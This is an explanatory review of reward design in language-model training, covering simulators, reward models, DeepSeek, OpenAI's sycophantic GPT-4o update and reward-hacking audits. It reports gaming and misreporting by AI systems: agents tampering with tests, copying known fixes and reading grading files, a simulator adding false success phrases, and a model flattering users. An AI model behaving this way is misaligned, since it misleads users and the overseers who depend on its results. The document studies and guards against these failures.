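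They attribute the advantage to more helpful error messages. The real environment gave a fixed message when an action failed, while the simulator's messages gave the reason, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such a message is useful if the conflict is real. But *GlobeBench* (2026) describes errors in which a simulator rejects an action for breaking a nonexistent rule, when the real environment would have accepted it.

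### Accuracy outside the training behaviour

Li, Wang and colleagues (December 2025) measured how often simulators predict the next state exactly. They also tested whether longer simulated interactions stay consistent with the real environment. They had different language models act as the policy inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the same model's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start.

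| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, exact predictions | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator, exact predictions | Fine-tuned simulator, consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
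| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 48.9% | one step only |

Fine-tuning on recorded interactions made a small simulator far more accurate than a much stronger model that had seen only three examples. The consistency ratios also suggest that many errors are harmless, such as a wrong description of a product that the policy ignores. If errors were independent, a WebShop simulator with 79.1% accuracy would get ten pages in a row exactly right less than 10% of the time, yet the success rate on replay was still two thirds of the original.

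The simulators were trained on GPT-4o's trajectories and were less reliable for models that behaved differently. On WebShop, the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6.0% of the time in the real environment, but when the actions it took in the simulator were replayed there, they succeeded only 1.0% of the time, a ratio of 0.16. Reward models have a similar coverage problem. A policy at the start of reinforcement learning may resemble GPT-4o-mini more than an expert, so a simulator trained on expert trajectories could be least accurate when training begins.

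On SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on a more varied set, with 1,000 trajectories from each of four other models, raised this to 0.81, but the average ratio for those four models fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. Starting the simulated shop from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

A simulator can also give the right reply while getting the state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the complete state of an environment, the tool the agent was calling and the tool's code, and had them predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. When nothing was supposed to change, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time. When one or two items had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply 80% of the time but got the state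 right only 22% of the time. With seven or more changes, it got the state right 4% of the time.

For example, a simulator might report an order as cancelled but fail to record the refund. The error doesn't show up until a later step depends on the refund. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it required exact matches even for values the models couldn't always determine, such as clock times. The models also answered without extended reasoning in the main test. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by storing the state separately and carrying each change forward, and reports better predictions than ordinary prompting in nine environments.

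### Training in an invented world

The Qwen team at Alibaba trained simulators for seven kinds of environment on more than 10 million recorded interactions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a judge scored the simulators' predictions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with real replies. The team's largest simulator averaged 58.7, just above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. For web search, no model scored above 38, because a simulator can't determine what a live search engine would return.

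Training policies in these simulators worked poorly until the team added instructions for each task. Without them, success on one tool-use benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5%, and on another it rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. With instructions that described the environment's hidden state and specified when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results, success reached 36.1% and 33.8%.

For search, the team avoided the accuracy problem by building 1,000 databases of invented facts, each with 300 to 500 rows, and extracting the correct answers with database queries. The simulator wrote search results that agreed with the database but left out part of the answer. Over the first 60 training steps, a policy trained this way reached 50.3 on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6 for a policy trained on a live search engine.

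The policy trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the policy trained on the live engine went down to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. The simulator was useful here because it differed from the real environment in a way the team had chosen. The database also fixed the right answer, regardless of what the simulator wrote.

The simulator itself learned to hack its reward, which came mainly from a language-model judge, by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. If this continued, a policy could receive a success message after a failed action. The team reduced the problem by basing a tenth of the reward on programmed checks and by judging fixed content, such as the text of a file, by exact match.

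### How much of the training was real

All these policies faced real environments or established benchmarks when researchers tested them. They differed in how much real information went into their training.

| Experiment | Real data behind the simulator | Real outcomes during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, predicted rewards alone | Task descriptions | None |
| Yang and colleagues, corrected mixture | Task descriptions | About 10% of groups |
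| Chen and colleagues, simulation only | 3,600 to 5,200 trajectories per environment | None |
| Chen and colleagues, with transfer | The same | 5,000 steps |
| Li, Inan and colleagues, imitation | 76 to about 5,000 example trajectories | No reinforcement learning |
| Li, Inan and colleagues, office tasks | Example trajectories | None |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, search | More than 10 million interactions | None |

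The simulator in the first row comes closest to training without real outcomes, and policies trained with it did worse than policies trained on real execution at both sizes and on both benchmarks. The other simulators used records of how real environments had behaved, even when the policy itself never interacted with one.

Executing a tenth of the groups also lets a developer see during training when predicted rewards stop tracking success. For the 9-billion-parameter policy, the run with these executions took only 19 more GPU-hours than the run without them.

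## Published training runs: what developers report

Developers of commercial models train at a larger scale than most research groups can afford, and some publish accounts of their training. These accounts show which rewards developers rely on and how some of those rewards failed. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a developer rarely trains a second large model as a control, often changes several things between versions, and chooses which failures to make public.

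### Weekly labels for Llama 2

Meta kept its reward models up to date by collecting new human labels throughout training. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and picked the better answer. They also recorded whether it was significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches.

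Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade as the policy's answers change, so it collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers before each new round of training. It trained five versions of the policy this way. Meta reports no run with a frozen reward model, so its account doesn't show how much the new labels added. Wolf and colleagues later found gains from a similar routine in simulation.

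Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. To make use of the annotators' four grades, it subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin was larger for pairs with a clear winner. When the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

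Close comparisons remained difficult for the reward models. The safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of safety pairs in which they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those in which they had rated one negligibly better. Across all ratings, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs in Meta's helpfulness test set, and the safety reward model on 64.5% of pairs in its safety test set. GPT-4, which Meta tried as an AI judge, agreed on 58.6% and 58.1% of the same pairs, but unlike the reward models, it had not been trained on these annotators' choices.

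For the first four versions, Meta used only rejection sampling. The smaller models also trained on the answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter policy. The third version learned only from the second version's answers. It improved overall but got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which it says fixed the problem.

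### DeepSeek-R1 and the last 400 steps

Less than two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used no learned rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems. One reward came from a program that compared each mathematical result with the known answer or ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

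DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a neural reward model in this run. It had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can therefore learn a great deal from sampled answers without human preference labels, provided that the problems have checkable answers.

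R1 itself also had to handle writing and general questions, for which DeepSeek used two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random positions, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, to keep the reward model from simply learning to prefer long answers. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

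DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one example run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell.

Codeforces measures programming ability, so the example shows that optimizing for the helpfulness score damaged reasoning. It doesn't show when the answers became less helpful. DeepSeek doesn't compare different cut-offs, so 400 steps is one developer's choice for one run. Stopping early would still make sense, because Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rises before it falls.

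R1 scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5. Some of that gain may come from training on judgements that resemble the test, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

DeepSeek later submitted its account to peer review at *Nature*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that this lets others verify and improve the algorithms. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

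### User ratings and a sycophantic update

Human feedback can also push a policy in the wrong direction. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

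OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

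Each change had looked beneficial alone. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.3 points towards the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 after either change alone, but the two together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training reinforces it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for different reasons:

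- The offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. These tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they rewarded the same agreeable answers as the new training signal.

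Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and released it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision, and now treats problems with behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

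OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish runs that removed one change at a time, so the role of user ratings is plausible but unproven. Lambert's intuition in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* is that reinforcement learning optimizes most strongly whichever reward is easiest to raise. The episode still shows that real people's approval can be a poor gold reward when the policy has also trained on it.

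### Reward mixes in 2026

In *GLM-5* (2026), the developer Z.ai describes training with several kinds of reward. For mathematics, science and code, judge models or evaluation programs passed or failed each answer. Coding agents trained on more than 10,000 software-engineering and terminal tasks with checkable outcomes. Z.ai also removed the KL penalty from reasoning training to make the policy improve faster.

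For general conversation, Z.ai combines rewards from three sources. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Reward models that output a score are consistent and efficient, but Z.ai considers them more vulnerable to reward hacking. Judges that generate an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai describes these trade-offs but doesn't publish measurements of them. Timor and colleagues showed that more sampling can average out random variation but not a consistent bias, so a developer with enough compute has reason to prefer judges that generate an evaluation.

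Z.ai trains GLM-5 partly on answers by skilled human writers, because optimising on model-written answers alone tended to make the text verbose and formulaic. Outside annotation companies also helped write some of the mathematics and science problems.

DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself grades sampled trajectories against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores with only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but its description of the method gives no figures for either claim.

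A policy that grades its own work may fail to notice the mistakes it makes, as in the self-rewarding experiments. Training it to judge can help, but only where a human annotation or a checkable answer reveals the mistake.

DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models and then combines them in a stage called on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. This stage doesn't use reward scores, but a specialist could still pass on a habit it learned from a faulty reward.

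Two other reports concern agents. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) covers rewards for coding, and the Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work.

| Report | Programmed checks | Learned or rubric-based judges | Human input described | Reward hacking disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Code and agent tasks; rules for some general tasks | Some reasoning tasks; general conversation | Expert-written answers; some problems | A general warning about score-only reward models |
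| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to check | The policy grades all other tasks | A "minimal set" of annotations | None in its account of the rewards |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Tests for software repairs | Web pages and long coding projects | User feedback; labels for testing a judge | Copied solutions, altered tests, padded code |
| *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* | Files, records and the state of services | Work that fixed checks cannot settle | Review of unclear audit cases | Four confirmed cases in 4,352 trajectories |

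These developers use learned judges mainly for work that a program cannot check. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, reveals less about its mix of rewards. Its post on sycophancy lists qualities it considers when choosing rewards, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The post doesn't give their weights, the number of human labels or the tasks that use programmed checks.

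### Agents that pass tests without solving the task

The Qwen team found that programmed checks also need repair. It builds coding tasks from changes programmers have made to public software projects. The agent receives the software as it was before the change, along with a description of the problem, and passes if its fix satisfies a set of tests. The team confirms that the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the corrected one.

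An agent can pass such tests by finding the original fix instead of working out its own. The team reviewed the attempts of one model, Qwen-Turbo, and compared pass rates for different behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix from an outside source | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
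| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving the solution had the highest pass rate, so training would tend to reinforce it. Tampering succeeded less often than ordinary work, perhaps because the team had already closed some loopholes. These figures are correlations, and agents may use certain shortcuts more often on hard tasks.

The team then added a judge to screen out badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. Across three versions of a software-repair benchmark, the rate of solutions obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the safeguards made the model worse.

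For web pages, the team uses judges with written criteria for function, appearance and layout. When judges only read the code, policies could raise their scores by making it longer. As an alternative, the team has an agent open the page in a browser and try it out, so extra code raises the score only if it improves what the agent observes.

The team also trained on feedback from users and gained 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. It considers users the most faithful judges of their own intentions and fairly hard to exploit. That may hold for coding, where users soon discover that a program doesn't work, but OpenAI's experience shows it doesn't hold for every kind of conversation.

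The team concludes from this work that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves, and that developers must keep improving the checks alongside the policy. Meta made a similar argument about its reward models in 2023. The new evidence extends the problem to programmed tests, but it comes from a few coding projects and can't establish a rule for every task.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

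OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a small reward error through several generations of models. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company eventually connected the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Answers with this personality averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other answers.

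OpenAI used a separate reward to teach its Nerdy personality a playful style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, it found that this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. Constitutional AI's policies picked up stock phrases in a similar way, but OpenAI's model also began using these words more where the reward was not applied. As mentions increased in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions.

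OpenAI thinks the habit grew stronger because the model's own answers were reused for training. Rewarded answers contained the word "goblin" more often, and some of the model's answers became examples for later supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate text. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become overused.

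OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the first step is fairly direct, because OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same problems. The contribution of the reused data is less certain, because OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.5 without the affected examples. An odd word is unusually easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, that bias could spread through training data in the same way and be much harder to trace.

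### How a hacked trajectory enters the training data

The Accio team audited Occamy-1.0's training environment for this kind of contamination. The tasks involve files, business records and online services. Programs check the resulting files and records where possible, and a model judges the remaining requirements. The agent's statement that it has finished is never sufficient evidence for grading.

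The team audited complete trajectories in three stages. Programs first searched for signs of manipulation, such as high rewards for very little work. A reviewer then read each trajectory in the context of its task, and a second reviewer independently checked every suspicious case. Finally, the team compared the most serious findings with the raw record of the agent's actions. It confirmed a case only if a specific action had manipulated the evaluation, and left cases with missing evidence for human review.

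In its latest audit of 4,352 trajectories, the Accio Team confirmed four cases of reward hacking, or about 0.09%. All four were attempts at the same task, which supports the team's conclusion that reward hacking at this model size came mainly from faulty tasks and evaluation software, not from strategic deception by the model. But four cases are few, and the strict standard of proof makes the count a minimum. The rate is a poor guide to other sets of tasks, since one more faulty task could have doubled it.

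The team's account of data selection may matter more than the rate. Developers often filter for tasks that a policy solves only some of the time, which should exclude impossible tasks. In the team's example, a task required a broken tool, but an agent could get the answer by reading the service's underlying database. The task then looked difficult but solvable, so the filter could select it for training.

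Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate tasks are impossible and the policy can cheat on five of them. A filter that removes tasks with no successes discards the 95 harmless ones and keeps the five on which the policy can learn to cheat. Even if cheating occurs in only 2% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make it a regular strategy.

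The team found other sources of false rewards. Some tasks asked for image analysis without providing a working tool, and the graders rewarded plausible but made-up analyses. Agents also found answers in grading files that were available too early, or in public copies of the original datasets. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent has stopped. It also applies the same restrictions and checks when selecting tasks as when training the policy.
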